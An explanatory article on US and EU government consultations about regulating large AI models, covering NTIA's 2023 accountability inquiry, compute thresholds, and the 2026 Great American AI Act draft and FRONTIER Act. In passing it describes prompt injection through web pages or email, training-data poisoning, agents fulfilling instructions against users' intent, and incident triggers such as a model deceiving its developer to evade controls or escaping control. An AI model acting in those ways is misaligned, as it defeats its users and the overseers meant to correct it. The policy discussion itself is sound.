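# Government consultations on regulating large AI models: audits, impact assessments and release standards

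## What is a government consultation, and which AI models do these ones concern?

A government consultation is a formal invitation to comment on a rule that a government is planning or might make. An agency or a legislator publishes a document and sets a deadline. Companies, researchers, campaign groups and private citizens send written answers, which usually become public. Since 2023 governments have held many consultations on large AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The recurring proposals are outside audits of developers, written studies of whom a model could harm, and conditions that a model must meet before release.

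Answering a government consultation calls more for technical knowledge than for a statement of preference. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute, published questions about the security of AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. One question in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is "What kinds of disclosures (if made mandatory or public) could potentially create new vulnerabilities?" To answer it well, a respondent has to know which facts about an agent's defences would help an attacker, and preferably has an example to cite. NIST gave people two months to respond, marked nine other questions as priorities for anyone short of time, and undertook to post every relevant comment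 unedited in the docket, the public file for the notice. The phrase "if made mandatory" was hypothetical, since CAISI was gathering information and not proposing to require any disclosure.

### From open questions to binding rules

Consultations differ in how much the government has already decided and in what it must do with the answers, and these two things are only loosely correlated.

A request for information, or request for comment, is the earliest kind of consultation. It lists questions without proposing a rule, and the agency does not have to reply to the responses. NIST stated that responses "may inform" CAISI's evaluations and guidelines. It also voluntarily promised to consider all relevant comments that arrived on time, but because the process does not end in a rule, there is little for a court to review. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA),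 which advises the President, made a slightly stronger commitment when it asked about AI accountability in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's daily journal of official notices. It said it would use the comments to write a report.

A government uses a discussion paper or white paper to set out its thinking, often including a preferred option, so that respondents can challenge it. Its legal duties to respondents vary by country. English courts have held since a 1985 case about school closures that a public body which consults must do so while its plans can still change, and must conscientiously take the responses into account, though it may reject them. US law has no general equivalent for papers of this kind.

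A discussion draft is the text of a bill that a legislator releases before formally introducing it. It is more settled than a request for information, so respondents can dispute a specific definition or number, but it is no more binding on the person who issues it. The legislator has no duty to consider the responses, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the US statute on how officials make rules, applies to agencies and not to Congress.

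Once a US agency proposes a binding rule, a legal procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking applies. It is set out in section 553 of the Act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. The agency first publishes a notice that gives its legal authority and either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues. Interested persons may then submit "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider the relevant material and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, and from then on it has the force of law.

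That duty is limited. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, and that an agency has to answer only the comments that courts would regard as "significant". A thousand copies of one letter may need only one reply. Comments matter because opponents can later challenge the rule in court. A court can strike down a rule that it finds arbitrary and capricious, and an agency that didn't answer a serious objection has given its opponents an argument. Companies' lawyers write comments partly to prepare for such a lawsuit.

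Two examples touch on AI. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would ban Americans from making some investments in foreign firms that work on sensitive technologies and require them to notify the Treasury of others. AI is one of the sectors the existing programme covers. Comments are due by 7 December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was aimed directly at model developers and proposed that companies building the largest models report regularly to the government. The proposal was based on an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

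Agencies can also issue interpretive rules and general statements of policy, which are exempt from the procedure because they do not have the force of law. An agency may still ask for views on them. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, did so until 31 July for a proposed policy statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws (preemption). Similarly, in *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited comments for one month on non-binding guidelines. Companies still had good reason to respond, because the Commission enforces the law in question and was explaining how it would interpret it.

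Finally, officials sometimes write the text jointly with outside parties, which gives outsiders more say over the wording than other forms of consultation do. In the US version, negotiated rulemaking, a committee of usually no more than 25 members, at least one of them from the agency, tries to agree on a proposed rule, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency need not accept the result, and whatever it proposes must still go through notice and comment. The EU used a looser form of joint drafting for its code of practice on general-purpose models.

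### General-purpose, frontier and open-weight models

The term "general-purpose AI model" comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and means a model that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other firms can build into their own products. This definition is hard to apply to borderline cases, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. The Commission will normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

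The test has exceptions. A model trained only to transcribe speech is out of scope, even if its training used ten times the threshold amount of computation, because it does only one thing. A model below the threshold is in scope if it is unusually versatile.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Today's frontier models will not qualify for long, so the term is awkward to use in a statute. The nearest EU category is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

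The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download and run it. A frontier model can be open-weight too, because the term refers to how a model is released, not how capable it is. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or see how they are used, so conditions that apply after release come too late. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act exempts developers who publish the weights under a genuinely free licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

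### Why many uses are harder to regulate than one

New York City already requires bias audits of some software that screens job applicants, and the auditor's task is fairly clear. The people affected are the applicants, and the auditor can compare the share of women the tool passes with the share of men. Under a long-standing benchmark used by US employment regulators, a group's pass rate should not fall below four-fifths of the highest group's.

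A general language model has no pass rate until somebody builds a hiring product on it, and others may be using the same model to draft contracts or tutor children. NTIA's 2023 notice in the Federal Register observed that downstream applications can differ from what developers originally intended, and asked how accountability measures could allow for uses that nobody yet knows. It also pointed to the difficulty of assigning responsibility. The developer may not see how a customer uses the model, and the customer may not know how the developer trained it, so an auditor has to decide whose data and decisions to examine.

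Governments could regulate each use of a model rather than the model itself, as they did with the hiring tools. This works for harms that arise from the use, but poorly for abilities the model has however it is used, such as skill at finding security holes or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The main argument for rules on the model itself is based on these abilities, and such rules need some way to determine which models they cover.

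### Drawing the line by training computation

Most governments that have tried to draw such a line have drawn it by the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers; regulators abbreviate it to FLOP. As the European Commission notes, the total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. For language models the usual rule of thumb is:

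training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. The six has a simple origin. For each token the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only that fraction counts.)

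Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost twice the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. In the United States, several bills on frontier models have set the threshold at 10²⁶. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security chose the same figure for its 2024 proposal. The model is well below that threshold and would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it on the same data.

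The lower European threshold, which determines whether a model counts as general-purpose, covers much smaller models. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ floating-point operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission suggested a lower figure in its consultation but later raised it, explaining that the smaller models it had used as examples were non-commercial research projects.

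*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for counting the operations used in training, even though people worry about what a model can do. More computation has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check it, for instance through the company that rents out the chips. And since computation is expensive, a high threshold applies to firms with the money to comply.

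The same study also describes the weaknesses of a threshold based on training computation. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach the same ability. Newer models also gain much of their skill from "thinking" longer when they answer, which a count of training operations can miss, and from training data that other models generated. Erben and colleagues conclude that regulators should use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, not as a fixed measure of ability. Someone would then have to keep updating the threshold.

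This seems right, and the EU's rules partly allow for it. The 10²⁵ figure creates only a presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than the number suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold as technology changes. A published number at least lets a company work out whether the presumption applies to its model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that the US administration had not released its new framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

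### Audit, impact assessment and release standard

In 2023 NTIA found that people used "audit" and "assessment" without standard definitions. "Assessment" often meant a company's internal review and "audit" an external one, but outsiders carried out some assessments and some companies audited themselves. A company that endorses "assessments" in its comment may therefore be offering only to check its own work. The definitions below are narrower.

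In an independent audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria.

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may harm and how those responsible will reduce the harm. It is carried out before the system is used or while it is in use.

A release standard is a condition that a developer must meet before making a model available; it answers "May this model go out?"

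## What did the United States ask about AI accountability in 2023, and what came of it?

NTIA noticed the loose use of "audit" and "assessment" while preparing its own consultation. In April 2023 the agency asked the public how outsiders could tell whether an AI system worked as its maker claimed, and how the government should help them. More than 1,400 people and organisations answered. NTIA published eight recommendations in March 2024, but in January 2025 a new president revoked the executive order that many of them relied on.

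### Why NTIA asked, and what it could do

Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, announced the consultation at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wells (2023) reported in *White House official seeks input on AI system policies during Pitt visit* that AI had already come up repeatedly in committee meetings on campus. Davidson told the audience that AI systems are often opaque and that companies should "bear responsibility for what they put out into the world", according to Rai in *Biden administration official talks AI accountability procedures at Pitt panel*.

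The White House had published a list of principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022, and NIST had followed in January 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Neither gave outsiders a reliable way to check whether a company was following it. Other governments had begun to require such checks. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest online platforms. It also cites the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and New York City's law on hiring software.

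As an advisory agency, NTIA could study the problem, bring people together and make recommendations, but it could not order developers to do anything. Commenters could at most influence a report that somebody with more power might act on. In *NTIA Seeks Comment on AI Accountability* (2023), the law firm Wiley suggested that companies building or using AI consider responding by the 12 June deadline because the report could affect later regulation.

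### Thirty-four questions

NTIA asked about a very wide range of systems. It adopted NIST's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, and added other automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights or opportunities. A formula for scoring loan applicants would count. NTIA mentioned large language models by name in only one of its 34 questions, which was about how accountability measures could inform people of what such a model was doing once another company had built it into a product.

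The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a market-oriented research centre, and its co-signatories complained in their *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that NTIA had defined AI too broadly and overlooked existing accountability mechanisms. They wanted the agency to identify any lasting market failures before proposing anything new.

NTIA divided its questions into six groups, beginning with whether audits are mostly for building trust among outsiders or for changing what happens inside the company. The answer affects the design of a rule, because an audit meant to inform customers has to be public and easy to compare with others, whereas a company may examine itself more honestly in private. BSA, a software trade association, warned in its comment that companies forced to publish internal assessments would produce less thorough ones.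 NTIA also asked whether accountability measures could backfire, after noting that an audit with too narrow a scope may create a "false sense" of assurance.

In a few questions, NTIA asked what AI policy could borrow from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and human rights. It expected AI accountability, at least at first, to resemble social and environmental reporting, where companies largely choose their own rules, more than financial auditing, where the rules are fairly uniform.

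Responsibility for an AI system is divided between developers and their customers, so NTIA asked where along this chain of companies to concentrate scrutiny. It also asked at what stage of a system's life audits should happen, and how often. Another question was whether riskier systems should come with a quality certificate on release, which would amount to a release standard if it were compulsory.

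Audits need evidence, so NTIA asked what records developers should keep and for how long. The law firm DLA Piper proposed three years after a system falls out of use. A group led by the independent music labels' trade body, whose members have copyrights to defend, wanted at least seven. In one question, NTIA described an employer with a new, custom-built hiring tool and no past results for an auditor to examine. The vendor may have useful data from other employers, or may have deliberately avoided collecting any to protect applicants' privacy.

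NTIA asked about barriers to accountability, including what audits cost, who should pay for them, and whether trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements or the lack of a federal privacy law got in the way. The last group of questions, on the government's own role, covered whether rules should apply to every sector or each sector should have its own, which agency would enforce a federal AI law, and what the government should fund.

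Respondents could answer as many questions as they liked. NTIA asked them to leave out confidential information because it would post their comments online. This request was sensible, but it limited what the agency could learn about testing at the leading AI companies, which had much of the relevant experience.

### The response

NTIA had received roughly 1,447 comments by 20 June, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The agency's final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), written mainly by the law professor Ellen Goodman, attributes about 1,250 comments to people writing for themselves and about 175 to organisations or people writing on their behalf. An NTIA employee read every comment. Industry accounted for 48 per cent of the institutional comments, campaign groups for 37 per cent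 and research bodies for 15 per cent.

Nearly half of the individuals who wrote in, close to 600 people, were alarmed that companies were training AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment, a subject NTIA had barely asked about. Goodman recorded the complaint but left the issue largely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which had their own inquiries. The most common concern among the public therefore had very little effect on the recommendations. The policy arguments that shaped them came mainly from organisations.

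Most of those organisations supported matching the level of scrutiny to the level of risk, and more than 90 per cent mentioned the importance of privacy and data protection. They disagreed about which requirements should apply to whom.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, called for mandatory audits. The Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, argued that companies would submit to assessments and audits only if the consequences affected what they cared about most, which voluntary measures did not do. Some AI developers and auditors also wanted obligations. Anthropic recommended mandatory pre-release adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. PwC, which sells audits, proposed that companies either disclose the results of an outside check or say that none had been done.

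The US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the Developers Alliance preferred voluntary measures. The practical case for this was that nobody had agreed on standards for auditing AI and few people were qualified to do it. The Chamber's technology arm also put the cost of auditing at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would hurt a start-up far more than Google. The Certification Working Group thought the costs were modest compared with what developers spend building a system. BSA wanted the law to require impact assessments by the companies themselves instead of independent audits.

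In its comment, OpenAI supported both voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release and licences for future models more capable than any that developers had shown to be safe. Microsoft also wanted licensing for highly capable models. Engine, which represents start-ups, warned that a compulsory licence would be a "regulatory moat" around companies that were already large. That worry is reasonable, because two of the best-known supporters of licensing were among those companies, but a rule that benefits them could still be a good idea.

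Three campaign groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, distrusted audits for a different reason. In a framework published that August, they argued that rules that rely mainly on audits tend to strengthen industry leaders and burden small firms, especially when companies audit themselves or hire the auditor. They wanted companies to be required to prove that their products were not harmful.

Much of this depends on whether standards must exist before audits are required. An auditor with no agreed criteria can give a clean report that means very little. Goodman and a co-author had earlier coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system. But companies have little reason to pay for auditors and standards that no law requires, so the government could wait indefinitely for the profession to mature. Goodman concluded that mandates would help it mature faster,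 and that the government should require audits of high-risk systems but might have to delay the start. That seems to be the better view, provided the delay has an end date, which the report did not give.

### One set of rules or many?

Companies in regulated industries mostly wanted to keep their existing regulators. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, wanted each sector's regulator to add specific requirements as needed, and Johnson & Johnson asked for rules specific to each use. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, thought the United States should rely on existing regulators and equip them to deal with AI.

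Some respondents wanted a central body to oversee AI across sectors. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, suggested a new federal agency or a Cabinet-level post. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago proposed a "meta-agency" to set baseline rules and lend expertise to other agencies. The Future Society, a non-profit, feared a race to the bottum among developers of general-purpose models if nobody regulated across sectors. Google DeepMind proposed a "hub-and-spoke" approach, in which a central agency such as NIST would guide the sectoral regulators and they would handle enforcement.

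Goodman recommended both sectoral and cross-sectoral regulation. A health regulator is well placed to judge a tool that reads X-rays, but a flaw in a model that thousands of companies adapt may cause small problems in many sectors without becoming any one regulator's job. Under the recommendation, sectoral agencies would keep their powers, and some part of the federal government would set common baselines and handle foundation models (roughly the same as general-purpose models). Goodman did not choose between creating a new agency and expanding an existing one.

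### Who should be liable?

If an employer uses a general-purpose model to reject job applicants unlawfully, the fault might lie with the employer, the firm that built the hiring product or the model's developer. Commenters tended to assign liability to others. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools, said that its customers decide how to use them and know the resulting risks. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for every harm could hold back progress.

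Other commenters proposed principles for sharing liability. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, wanted it to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent or reduce harm. The Campaign for AI Safety compared AI developers to polluters and wanted joint responsibility along the chain. Senator Dick Durbin's comment opposed any liability exemption for those who develop, deploy or use AI. ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on AI audits, thought auditors should also be liable if they falsely certified compliance. Several commenters wanted legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

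Victims can't sue over harm they don't know about. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used AI, let alone have access to the training data that would help prove discrimination. Disclosure and audits could supply that evidence. A good audit could also help a defendant argue that it took reasonable care. Goodman treated the allocation of liability as largely beyond the report's scope and expected courts, agencies and legislatures to decide it.

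### Eight recommendations

NTIA published the report on 27 March 2024. Goodman described accountability as a chain in which independent people use information about a system to evaluate it, and regulators, courts and customers use those evaluations to impose consequences. A break in one link weakens the rest, so even detailed disclosure does not create accountability if nobody examines it or acts on it. NTIA grouped its recommendations under three headings.

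| Heading | What NTIA recommended to the federal government |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors |
| Guidance | Improve standard disclosures, for example through AI "nutrition labels" |
| Guidance | Work out how liability rules apply to AI and supplement them where necessary |
| Support | Invest in evaluators, test data, computing power and access to models |
| Support | Fund research on testing, on tools for outside access and on tracing the origin of AI content |
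| Regulatory requirements | Require independent evaluation and inspection of high-risk models and systems, as needed |
| Regulatory requirements | Build capacity to deal with risks that cross sectors, including national registries |
| Regulatory requirements | Require contractors and grant recipients to follow sound AI practices |

The idea of labels came from NTIA's questions about whether companies should report in a standard form and how to explain the results to the people affected. PwC called the lack of a standard reporting framework one of the greatest barriers to accountability. Developers were already publishing "model cards", short documents on what a model is for and how it performs, but each developer chose what to include. If a card had little about training data, readers could not tell whether there was little to report or the company had preferred to leave it out. Other commenters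 feared that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. NTIA proposed standardising the basics and adjusting the detail to the audience, with a plain label for the public and sensitive material only for people with safeguards in place.

In its 2023 notice, NTIA particularly wanted views on certifying auditors, among other ideas. ForHumanity asked for certified auditors with professional duties and liability for false assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that AI companies might avoid hiring rigorous auditors. But strict entry requirements would shrink an already small supply of auditors, and certification does not change who pays them. Goodman cautiously concluded that guidelines would probably include certification, and recommended that auditors meanwhile disclose their methods and how they define independence.

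NTIA had asked how the government could use its purchasing power. Microsoft suggested that vendors selling critical AI systems to the government should attest that they follow NIST's risk framework. An academic working group wanted agencies to hire an independent evaluator at the same time as they bought an AI tool. The recommendation on contractors also relied on purchasing power, but it required neither the attestation nor the evaluator. An advantage of this approach is that the government can set terms for its own suppliers without regulating the whole market.

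The boldest recommendation was compulsory evaluation, and NTIA's press office led with it, announcing that the agency was calling for independent audits of high-risk AI systems (NTIA, 2024). The report itself was more cautious, recommending that agencies require evaluations "as needed", some before release, and give further thought to certifying certain high-risk models. It also proposed national registries of high-risk AI deployments and of audits that could be made public, and a database of incidents.

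What counted as high-risk remained unclear. Goodman pointed to categories that the White House budget office had drafted for the government's own AI, based on whether a use affects people's rights or safety. But Goodman acknowledged that it is difficult to label AI as high-risk without reference to a specific use. NTIA left open-weight models to a separate inquiry it had opened the month before.

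### What happened after January 2025

The recommendations depended on the White House, Congress and other agencies to carry them out. Several recommendations built on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which contained over 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. When President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, the work based on it lost its mandate. By then, no agency had imposed a general audit requirement on AI models.

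The parts that lasted best concerned the government's own use of AI and its ability to test models. One day after NTIA's report came out, the White House budget office told agencies to test AI that affects rights or safety before using it, and to assess its impact. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept both requirements for "high-impact" uses, and issued a companion memo on buying AI. NTIA doesn't deserve much credit for these requirements, because the budget office had already published its draft in November 2023. The rules apply directly to agencies, and to their suppliers only through contracts.

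NTIA had wanted Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within NIST. The institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its mission moved towards standards, national security and competitiveness, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also backed research on evaluating models and a national programme that gives researchers computing power and data, both of which NTIA had asked for. So NTIA's two recommendations under "support" fared better than most.

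The Action Plan did not take up compulsory audits, certified auditors or national registries of high-risk systems and audits. It generally opposed new obligations on developers. According to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, it recommended keeping federal AI funding away from states with overly restrictive rules. The plan also omitted the liability recommendation, for which NTIA had proposed a government meeting of legal experts.

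Several of these ideas later appeared in legislation. A California law of September 2025 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one and to notify a state office of serious safety incidents. This covers some of what NTIA wanted from standard disclosures and an incident database, but only in one state and for a narrower set of models. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. New York adopted incident reporting for frontier developers in December 2025. Senators Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law, which is close to what Durbin had asked for in his comment two years earlier.

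Wiley observed in *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* that federal and state lawmakers were already trying to enact similar requirements when the report appeared, so not all of this should be attributed to NTIA's influence. The consultation may have given lawmakers arguments, or they may have drawn on the same campaigners and companies that had written to NTIA. The state laws are also not secure, because in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at state laws that his administration regards as obstructing federal AI policy.

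## How has the United States gathered views on frontier AI since 2025?

Since January 2025 the US government has gathered views on frontier AI mainly in three ways. Agencies published requests for information, as NTIA had done in 2023. Two members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft, then a bill seven weeks later. The White House negotiated an agreement with a few large companies. So far only the negotiated agreement has led companies to promise outside audits by a fixed date, but it also gave everyone else the least chance to comment.

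### Two requests from agencies

Three days after revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, President Trump signed a new one that gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation published a request for information on behalf of the White House science office on 6 February 2025 and took comments until 15 March. NTIA had asked 34 questions, but this time officials in effect asked only which policy actions should come first. They suggested about twenty topics, from chips and energy to intellectual property and export controls, and let respondents choose.

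In April 2025 the White House announced that it had received more than 10,000 comments, roughly seven times as many as NTIA had received. The number was probably higher partly because an open question is easy to answer. But the answers are hard to weigh against each other because they can address unrelated issues, such as faster permits for power lines and payment for novelists.

Parts of the plan, published that July, resemble what leading developers had requested. Anthropic had asked for government testing of models for national-security risks, tighter controls on chip exports and much more electricity, and the plan addressed all three. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan partly met this request with a funding penalty for states that restrict AI. OpenAI also wanted the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted work, which many artists and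 writers opposed in their comments, but the plan did not address copyright.

The evidence that companies wrote the plan is weak. The January order had already made American "dominance" in AI the goal, and Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in a speech in Paris while the comment period was still open. Companies that asked for things the administration already wanted were likely to get them. Officials published the comments without explaining how they had used them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies influenced the plan or the administration already agreed with them. Goodman's earlier report for NTIA cited individual comments throughout, so readers could see which arguments it accepted.

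The plan also called for another consultation, and in September 2025 the White House science office asked businesses and the public which federal rules were holding back AI. People who thought there were too few rules could still respond, but none of the questions was obviously about that.

CAISI's January 2026 request on AI agents was much narrower and more technical. CAISI described three sources of danger. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, or tamper with the model's training data. The model may also do damage without an attacker, for example by satisfying the letter of its instructions in a way its user never intended. CAISI asked how these threats differ from those to ordinary software, how to test for them, and how to limit what an agent can access.

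This kind of request suits an agency that writes voluntary guidelines, because the agency can use a good answer without waiting for a new law. But the comments could shape the content of CAISI's work more than its direction, because CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February, about three weeks before the comment period closed.

Agency requests are the most open route the government has used, since anyone can answer them and read the answers. They are also fairly quick. The Action Plan took less than six months from question to publication. But they lack legal force, and neither the Action Plan nor a CAISI guideline requires developers to do anything.

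### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Four other members, two from each party, joined the release. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office asked for feedback from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before the bill's formal introduction.

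Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan agreed to the draft in return for federal oversight of frontier developers, and cited as one reason the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced in April. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, joked that everyone hated the compromise.

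The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $50 million in the previous year to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about serious safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in revenue would also have to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An independent verification organisation licensed by CAISI would examine these larger developers every six months.

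In exchange, states could no longer enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Both this preemption and the duties on developers would expire after three years. Since the first audits were not due for a year, each company would go through only about four rounds before the law lapsed, unless Congress renewed it.

The rest of the draft had little to do with frontier models. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and the government would fund AI teaching in schools, forecast employment in occupations sensitive to AI and study liquid cooling for data centres.

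### Who objected, and why

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Some wanted more regulation and others wanted less.

Those who wanted more regulation objected most to preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock thought the federal part of the draft was the best yet proposed, but that the whole draft would do more harm than good because it would override too many state laws.

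California, New York and Illinois already have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Bullock would have called the draft a very reasonable compromise if it had replaced those laws with stronger federal versions. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how broadly a court would interpret it.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, provides good evidence for this worry. It lists two further California laws that the draft would override. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the draft had no similar duty for the smaller developers whom that law covers. The other requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video, and the draft would have overridden part of it in favour of voluntary federal standards. Even by the sponsors' account,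 then, the draft would not have replaced these state requirements with equivalent federal ones.

People who wanted less regulation had a different complaint, that three years of preemption was too little in return for accepting federal audits. The moratorium some of them preferred, which Congressman Jay Obernolte and others had backed in 2025, would have overridden most state AI laws and, as Bullock puts it, replaced them with essentially nothing. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the draft and warned in a press release from Obernolte's office about falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

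Three states had passed laws on frontier models, and Bullock notes that the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois are substantially identical to California's. A company that complies with one of these laws has done most of the work needed to comply with the others. This weakens the argument that state laws form a conflicting patchwork, but the argument is stronger as a prediction because the next state could pass a quite different law.

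### What changed in seven weeks

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages long and keeps only the part about frontier models.

| | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $50 million in yearly revenue; more duties above $500 million | All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for "large" and "very large" ones |
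| Outside audits | Every six months for developers above $500 million | Yearly for large developers; very large ones also need an assessment report at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Preemption | State laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | New state duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
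| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal law on AI | No provision |
| Emergency power | No provision | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model |

The FRONTIER Act covers smaller developers than the June draft did and is more lenient toward mid-sized ones. Under the June draft, a start-up with no revenue could train a frontier model without any obligations to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish a report when it released the model and disclose serious incidents. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

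A developer must meet both tests to face audits, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would not be audited. The draft would have required a licensed verifier to check a company earning $600 million a year twice annually. That company's three-year revenue would be about $1.8 billion, well short of the top tier, so the July bill would require only a yearly audit, and the auditor wouldn't need a licence.

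The July bill would require two kinds of review. In the yearly audit, an outside party would check whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company could legitimately pass with a weak one. A licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The June version would have required both reviews for every large developer, but the July version would require the verifier's review only for very large ones.

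If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this is adequate, and the government receives that opinion. A company that refuses access or skips a report risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill has no fine for rejecting the recommended changes, a gap Bullock had criticised in the June draft.

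The July bill requires developers to report incidents much sooner, but it also makes a smaller concession to them. In the June draft, a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures was a reportable incident in itself. The July bill drops this and adds two other triggers: actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Both versions cover theft of the model's parameters and loss of control over the model. If users found a way past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons, and the developer fixed it before anyone was hurt, the developer would have had to report this under the June draft but probably not under the July bill.

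### The power to stop a model

The emergency power, which has no counterpart in the draft, depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

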